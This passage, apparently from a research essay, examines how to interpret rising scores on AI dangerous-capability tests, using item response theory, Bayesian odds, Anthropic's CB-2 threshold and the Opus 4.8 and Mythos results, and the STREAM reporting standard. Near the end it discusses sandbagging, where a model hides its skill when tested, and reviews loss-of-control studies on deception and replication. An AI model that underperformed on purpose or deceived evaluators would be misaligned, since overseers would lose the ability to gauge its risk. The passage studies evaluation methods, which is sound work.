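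Desai and colleagues tested more directly whether two benchmarks measure different things. They fitted the models' answers once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each, then compared how well each version predicted held-back answers. Using separate abilities barely improved the predictions for knowledge and reasoning, but improved them much more for refusing harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals. Evaluators could run the same check on hazardous tasks and their harmless twins. If one ability predicts both sets equally well, the harmless tasks measure most of what the hazardous ones do.

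### Which questions improved

A total score hides which questions a model gained on. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the result on each question. Its basic formula is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker and b is the difficulty of the question. When they are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. A fuller version, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also uses, adds two properties of the question:

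P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weak from strong test-takers. For a question with four options (c = 0.25), a = 1 and b = 0, raising θ from 0 to 1 increases the chance of passing from 62.5% to about 80%. On a harder question with b = 2, the same gain in ability increases it only from 34% to 45%.

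A real gain in ability should raise scores across the test in a predictable pattern. Differential item functioning means that one group passes a question more often than another group with the same overall skill. Examination boards check for it to find questions that are unfair to some candidates, and evaluators can check for it when they compare old and new models.

In the invented case, suppose that 50 of the 100 tasks require a strict file format and the other 50 accept plain text.

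| Tasks passed (invented case) | Old model | New model | Expected of the new model from its plain-text results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text (50) | 30 | 37 | 37 |
| Strict format (50) | 20 | 33 | 28 |
| **Total** | **50** | **70** | **65** |

To find the expected figure, we set the old model's ability at 0. If we treat all tasks of one kind as equally hard, its pass rates of 60% on plain-text tasks and 40% on strict ones give difficulties of −0.41 and 0.41. The new model passes 74% of the plain-text tasks, which puts its ability at 0.64. For the strict tasks, the formula gives an expected pass rate of 56%, or 28 tasks, but the new model passes 33.

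A format artefact would produce extra passes like these 5, which match the 5 points that disappear in the common harness. With several models from each generation, evaluators could check this without relying on the formula. They would compare older and newer models that pass the same number of plain-text tasks and see whether the newer ones pass more of the strict tasks.

With only one attempt at each task, this evidence would be weak. The standard error of the 5 extra passes would be about 7, so chance could easily produce them. Evaluators would need over 400 tasks of each kind to reduce the standard error to 2.5 passes per 50 tasks.

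The method also needs some questions without the artefact. If all 100 tasks required the strict format, better formatting would look the same as greater ability, and no question would stand out. An unusual gain can also reflect real ability. If the strict tasks involved more programming, for example, the new model might have done better on them because it was better at programming. So someone has to read the questions and work out what the unusual ones have in common.

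*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a 2026 position paper, gives a real example of such an investigation, using a simple deduction test about which animals are afraid of which. The paper grouped the questions by which models passed them, and the groups largely followed the answers rather than kinds of reasoning. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models apparently tended to choose particular animals, which the total score would not have revealed.

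The paper also shows how item-level data can expose bad questions. Success on one MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84 with the score on the rest of the test. For other questions the correlation was near zero or negative, so models with higher scores on the rest of the test did no better on them, or did worse. Such questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

### Estimating skill from many tests

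Evaluators can also look for a few underlying capabilities that explain scores on many tests. Kearns compares three ways to do this, using 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard and their scores on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

Latent factor models, which social scientists use to study human abilities, treat each score as a weighted mixture of hidden capabilities plus an error specific to the test. They ignore the size of the AI model. Observational scaling laws, an approach from computer science, compress the scores into principal components and use those to predict other scores, but leave no room for test-specific error. Kearns combines features of both in a "structured capabilities model":

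transformed scores = weights × capabilities + test-specific error

The capabilities depend partly on the logarithm of the model's number of parameters, the values set during training. The transformation allows for guessing and for scores levelling off near 100%. The error term can absorb a quirk that affects only one test, such as an unusual prompt, so the quirk isn't counted as a capability.

An ordinary factor model found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tests' shared variance and rose with model size. In Kearns's model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But a version that kept the transformation but left out model size produced almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size improved two measures that balance fit against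 complexity and slightly worsened other measures of fit.

Kearns then tested how well each approach predicted the best scores on a set of questions left out of the analysis.

| Approach | Average squared error on the left-out questions |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The new model did better than the observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the improvement in the average came from a single set, which was about the order of events. The model is promising, but these results don't establish that it predicts better.

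The statistical model would also struggle with the artefacts in a dangerous-capability evaluation. None of the 19 test sets measures dangerous skills, and all are multiple choice, so skill at that format would affect scores on every set and could be mistaken for a capability. The method also requires parameter counts, which developers of leading closed models usually keep secret.

### What these methods need

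All of these methods need more data than most evaluations provide. Old models have to remain available, as in uplift trials that retest them, because a factorial design can't use a single score published last year. A model behind a commercial interface can also change or disappear. Wang and colleagues warn that they couldn't fully pin down the versions they tested, so a later rerun might use a slightly different model under the same name.

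Repeated runs are also rare. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs. Grading adds variation too, yet Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on testing AI agents reported no measure of how far graders agreed beyond chance.

Academic benchmarks often lack even simpler checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as an argument that the design better captured what users want. 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review mostly didn't cover developers' own tests, so we can't infer from these figures how common the problems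 are in dangerous-capability evaluations.

Bean and colleagues also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required a structured output format. They recommend separately testing whether models can produce the required format, as warm-up tasks do, and allowing retries. This takes much less work than a full factorial design and would catch part of the interface artefact in the invented case.

Item-level analysis needs the result for every question, which evaluators already have but rarely publish. The OpenEval archive was built for the position paper on item-level data to show that sharing these results is practical. It contains more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Some of its datasets cover as few as 11 models, which would make it difficult to compare model generations on them.

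One objection to publishing questions and answers is that it makes contamination worse. The paper suggests holding some questions back, checking who gets access, or delaying release for a fixed period. It argues that publishing them also helps developers filter test questions out of their training data. This argument is less convincing for weapons tests, where the questions themselves may be hazardous.

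Outsiders could look for a format artefact without seeing the questions or learning any virology from them. A developer could publish a table with a code for each question, its answer format, the date it was written and whether each model passed on each run. Outsiders could then check whether the gains were concentrated in one format or among the older questions, and trusted reviewers could read the few questions that stood out.

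## When a benign explanation may discount a warning

A developer usually has to decide about a release before anyone has run a factorial experiment or written a set of harmless twins. The developer has a higher score, a plausible explanation such as longer answers or a better harness, and perhaps a few days. How much the explanation should reduce concern depends on how likely the score would be if the model were not dangerous, and on the consequences of a wrong decision.

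### The odds before and after an explanation

Bayes' rule gives the answer to the first part:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the rise if the model has crossed the threshold ÷ chance of the rise if it has not)

Suppose evaluators think, before testing, that a new model has a 20% chance of having crossed some danger threshold, or odds of 1 to 4. The score then rises by 20 points. They expect a rise this large 80% of the time if the model's capability has really grown past the threshold, and 10% of the time if it has not. The rise is 8 times as likely in the first case, so the odds that the model has crossed the threshold become 2 to 1.

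Then someone notices that the new model's answers are twice as long. The evaluators now think an artefact could easily produce such a rise, so they increase the 10% to 40%. Rerunning the test with answers of equal length could resolve much of the uncertainty. Suppose the gap would remain 80% of the time if the model has crossed the threshold and 20% of the time if it has not.

| What the evaluators know (invented) | Odds | Probability of having crossed |
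|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The score rose by 20 points | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| It rose, and longer answers could explain it | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The gap survived at equal length | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The gap disappeared at equal length | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The untested explanation halves the probability to 33%, which is still above the evaluators' estimate of 20% before the test. If the artefact made the rise just as likely without real growth as with it, the probability would fall to 20% but no lower. A benign explanation can therefore cancel the evidence from a test, but evaluators need further evidence, such as the rerun in which the gap disappeared, to show that the model is safer than they first thought.

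The two cases in the formula are "crossed" and "not crossed". Replacing them with "real" and "artefact" would be a mistake, because even when most of a rise is artefact, the remaining points can still put the model over the threshold.

### Unequal costs

A safeguard is worth its cost when

probability of having crossed × harm prevented if it has > cost of the safeguard

Dividing the cost by the harm prevented therefore gives the lowest probability at which the safeguard makes sense. The units here are invented.

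| Measure | Cost | Further harm prevented if the model has crossed | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous requests | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Check the identity of every biology user | 5 | 25 | 20% |
| Cancel the release | 10 | 20 | 50% |

At a probability of 67%, all three measures are worth taking. The untested explanation about longer answers lowers the probability to 33%, which is enough to drop the cancellation but not the identity checks. If the whole gap disappears in a rerun, the probability falls to 11%, and the filter is still worthwhile. So a good explanation justifies relaxing the most burdensome measures first, and may never justify relaxing the least burdensome ones.

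Nobody can estimate the harm from a pandemic weapon well enough to fill in such a table with real figures. But an estimate that was wrong by a factor of five would still lead to the same decision about the filter, though it would change the decision about cancelling.

Anthropic roughly follows this logic with CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. It says it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, and it applies the protections by default to new models at the public frontier. Once the protections are in place, arguing over artefacts in the virology scores has little practical effect.

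### The case for discounting

If evaluators never accepted a benign explanation, they would raise many false alarms. According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4. If each of ten independent tests had a 10% chance of a false alarm, 65% of harmless models would trigger at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Adding tests increases this percentage, so a rule of acting on every alarm would penalize developers for testing more thoroughly.

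False alarms also do harm. Biologists lose help with legitimate work, and specialists spend weeks investigating a threat that doesn't exist while another goes unexamined. After several false alarms, people are likely to take the next warning less seriously.

The tests are weak enough to make this a real concern. Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. In the laboratory trial with models from that summer, help from a model made no clear difference, which gives their conclusion some support.

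### Who offers the explanation

The developer normally chooses the tests, runs them, explains the results and benefits from a low rating. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find, because a high rating brings extra safety work. Even an honest team that wants to release a model will look harder for an artefact behind a worrying score than behind a reassuring one.

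Suppose a developer would come up with a plausible artefact in 90% of cases where its model has not crossed the threshold, and in 60% of cases where it has. Hearing the explanation should then divide the odds that the model has crossed the threshold by only 1.5. In the invented case, the probability would fall from 67% to 57%. A fall to 33% would be appropriate only if evaluators had independent grounds for thinking that the artefact is large.

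Outsiders can rarely check a benign explanation, because developers publish so little. Ho and Berg found that they could do little more than take the developers' word, even for the companies that disclosed most. Four of the eight developers they examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently not said whether they tested for biological risk. Suspicion falls mainly on companies that publish scores, because the others never have to explain a rise.

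Ho and Berg would trust tests by outside organizations more, but these organizations tested less often and sometimes did not name the models they tested. Some may also lack access to models before release.

They nevertheless thought that Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its protections for Opus 4, because the tests could neither show that the model was dangerous nor rule it out, and the risk was plausible. Weak evidence can therefore make a benign explanation believable and still be a reason for caution.

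### Two results that Anthropic set aside

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, is a good case for judging a developer's explanation because Anthropic published the scores that count against its own explanation. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not exceed Claude Mythos Preview in chemical and biological capability. Anthropic therefore ran only automated tests, without red-teaming or uplift trials, and carried over its earlier conclusion about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. But Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the automated tests.

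In the DNA screening test, the scorer seems to have wrongly failed Mythos Preview. That explanation removes the evidence that Opus 4.8 is more dangerous than Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show how dangerous either model is.

The other was the RNA task, where Opus 4.8 ranked the full set of test sequences slightly better. Anthropic replied that someone developing a sequence would pursue only the most promising candidates and added a measure of how well each model ranked the top 5%.

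| RNA task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of all test sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Ranking of the top 5% (new measure) | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| Median design (new measure) | 6.84 | 8.98 |

The argument about candidates is sensible. Still, a developer that can add measures after testing can often find one that puts its models in a convenient order, and Anthropic says it added these two because they separate recent models better. The new measures also have no human baseline, so they can't show whether either model falls short of an expert. (Anthropic did keep its published benchmarks on the old measures, and Opus 4.8 passed the 90th percentile of human participants on the full ranking.)

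Discounting the warning seems justified here because results that don't depend on the measures Anthropic added also support its conclusion. Mythos Preview does better on the score for the best design, which earlier cards had already reported, on all five versions of the test on virus shells, and on seven of nine general life-science tests. The difference of 0.018 in the full ranking, from eight attempts per model, could easily be chance.

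Skipping the trials with people is harder to defend. One outside critic objected that the earlier conclusion carries over only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable on *every* relevant point. That standard may be too strict, since two noisy tests will often disagree with the rest. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at the one step an attacker needs help with, or explain it more clearly to a beginner. Automated tests of the model alone would miss the clearer explanation.

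### The revised CB-2 threshold

Anthropic had also rewritten CB-2 between the two releases.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps to make and use the weapons | Stands in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
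| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments hold under either wording. The critic replied that the new threshold is higher, so a model that fails to reach it might still have reached the old one. The new threshold does require more help, since replacing an expert is more than helping one, but it requires less damage, so "clarification" seems too mild a word. For example, a model that halved the work of an expert-backed team might cross only the old threshold, while one that replaced a rare specialist in making a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 might cross only the new one.

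Opus 4.8 has still been assessed against the old wording, though indirectly. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview under that wording, with red-teaming and uplift trials, and found that it fell short. If Opus 4.8 is no more capable, it falls short too. That conclusion depends entirely on the comparison between the two models, so any error in the assessment of Mythos Preview would also affect it. Anthropic also remains unsure how much these models could speed up people who already have the expertise, which is closer to what the old wording covered.

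### Scores that are too low

Artefacts can also lower a score and hide a dangerous capability. The simplest example is a model refusing to answer, which evaluators usually deal with by testing a helpful-only version. Even this version may not show the model's full skill, because the extra training used to remove refusals can damage it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, mention two tests on which OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. Testing both versions and reporting the higher score takes little extra work and helps guard against this problem.

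A model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the VCT, describes this as a growing source of uncertainty that nobody has conclusively solved. Developers can look for signs of it in transcripts, but finding none is weaker evidence against sandbagging if the model can underperform without writing about it.

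In September 2026, a group of outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1. They agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but thought the RNA task might have understated its skill because the model's budget was small. The model had a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at about $50. People had two to three hours, and the reviewers priced an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had received 2 to 10 times the resources, but their own prices give a ratio of 6 to 15, before adding the cost of the model's graphics processor.

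An attacker will spend whatever helps, so a better test than equal spending is whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. Scores at several budgets would show this, and the reviewers asked Anthropic to publish them. A higher RNA score alone would probably not have changed the decision, since Anthropic based it mainly on the model's poor strategic judgement and lack of new ideas.

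That makes their second complaint more important. Only a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, made the judgement about strategy and ideas, and only three assessed the help with chemical weapons. If a third of all suitable chemists could get dangerous help from the model, three chosen at random would all fail to get it about 30% of the time, and ten would all fail less than 2% of the time.

Third, the reviewers complained that they found no sign of an independent check on the chemical and biological conclusions, although outsiders had received a version of the model to assess other risks. Outside partners did run or grade several of the biological exercises, but grading a plan doesn't involve judging whether the evidence as a whole supports Anthropic's decision. The reviewers suggested giving an assessor all the unpublished data behind the decision and letting it publish its own view, as SecureBio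 had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Ruling a danger out

SecureBio ranks evidence on biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual incidents. Developing a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A large enough laboratory trial costs millions and may be out of date when the next model appears, so tests are the best evidence that anyone can afford to collect for every release.

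Besides comparing models, dangerous-capability tests are most useful for ruling out dangers. A high score is ambiguous, as Ho and Berg also argue. But if a model lacks knowledge that the real task requires, and evaluators have tried hard to elicit it, the model probably can't help much with the task. SecureBio adds that a rule-out is only as good as the elicitation behind it, and that wrongly ruling out a danger does far more harm than a false alarm.

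A low score is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless if elicitation sometimes fails. Suppose a harmless model scores low 95% of the time, and a dangerous one only 2% of the time when elicitation works. A low score is then about 47 times as likely from a harmless model, which is very strong evidence. Now suppose elicitation fails in one test out of five, and that a dangerous model then scores low 80% of the time. Overall, the dangerous model now scores low 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 80% = 17.6% of the time, and the ratio drops to about 5.

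How a benign explanation affects a rule-out depends on whether the artefact raised or lowered scores. Leaked answers raise scores, so a low score is better evidence of safety if the model had seen the answers than if it hadn't. A faulty harness lowers scores, so if a rise came from repairing the harness, the earlier low scores can't rule out the capability, and neither can the low scores of any other model that ran in the old harness.

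A developer that says longer answers raised a score has conceded that shorter answers can lower one, as Anthropic argued for Mythos 5. It can't dismiss a high score on such a test and then be reassured by a low score on the same test, unless it has controlled for length both times.

### What a report must disclose

Several criteria in STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, would help an outsider check a benign explanation. McCaslin and colleagues developed the standard with feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for each it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

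| Explanation for the change in score | What the report should disclose under STREAM |
|---|---|
| Better writing | Who wrote the rubric, whether graders knew if a person or a model had written the answer, and how far they agreed |
| Better use of tools | Prompts, tools, software around the model, and limits on time and tokens |
| Fewer refusals | Which safeguards were active, how evaluators tried to get round them, and how far refusals affected the results |
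| Chance | The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty |

Under the standard, developers should also say which results would rule a capability in or out, and whether they decided this before running the test. They should say what would prove their overall conclusions wrong and describe any notable disagreements about them. These criteria would make it much harder to introduce a new explanation or measure after seeing an unwelcome score.

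Two of the invented examples in the standard show why testing conditions matter. In one, the evaluators treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. In another, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better software, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. McCaslin and colleagues don't connect the examples, but if both described the same test, only the 47.3% score would count as strong evidence that the model lacks the skill. A reader who saw only that score wouldn't know how much the result depended on the testing conditions.

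When details could help an attacker, the standard lets a developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. So secrecy about a weapons test is a poor reason to leave an explanation unchecked.

STREAM has gaps as a guide to interpreting rising scores. It applies to one report at a time. Retesting the previous model under the new conditions is often the most direct check on a benign explanation, but STREAM's checklist doesn't require it. The checklist also has no separate item on contamination. And because STREAM grades only the reporting, a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

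### How often researchers rule out alternatives

Some evidence on this comes from studies of loss of control, the danger that people can no longer predict or steer an AI system. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and autonomous replication. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 ratings in all.

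Ruling out alternative explanations was one of several criteria for construct validity and had no separate score. Three reviewers rated construct validity independently, then agreed on a joint rating.

| Construct validity | What the rubric says about alternative explanations | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | The study tested and ruled them out, or addressed them | 7 |
| Proceed with caution | Some remain untested and viable | 15 |
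| Insufficient | The study did not address obvious ones | 3 |

We can't conclude that 18 of the 25 failed to rule out alternatives, because a vague definition could also lower a rating. The ratings are also rough, since the three reviewers all agreed only 60% of the time across all the kinds of validity they rated.

The rubric's example of a test that deserves caution measures persuasion by whether a model completes a task, though the result could reflect writing quality. In tests of whether models know they are being tested, a model may instead remember a public benchmark. The study that controlled for this best found evidence against that ability.

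Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control to be "weakly plausible" on this evidence, and say that the label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. They think regulators should respond to weak evidence by collecting better evidence, without dismissing the risk or raising a short-term alarm. The studies cover models only up to mid-2025, so an alternative explanation that was reasonable for those models may not hold for later ones.
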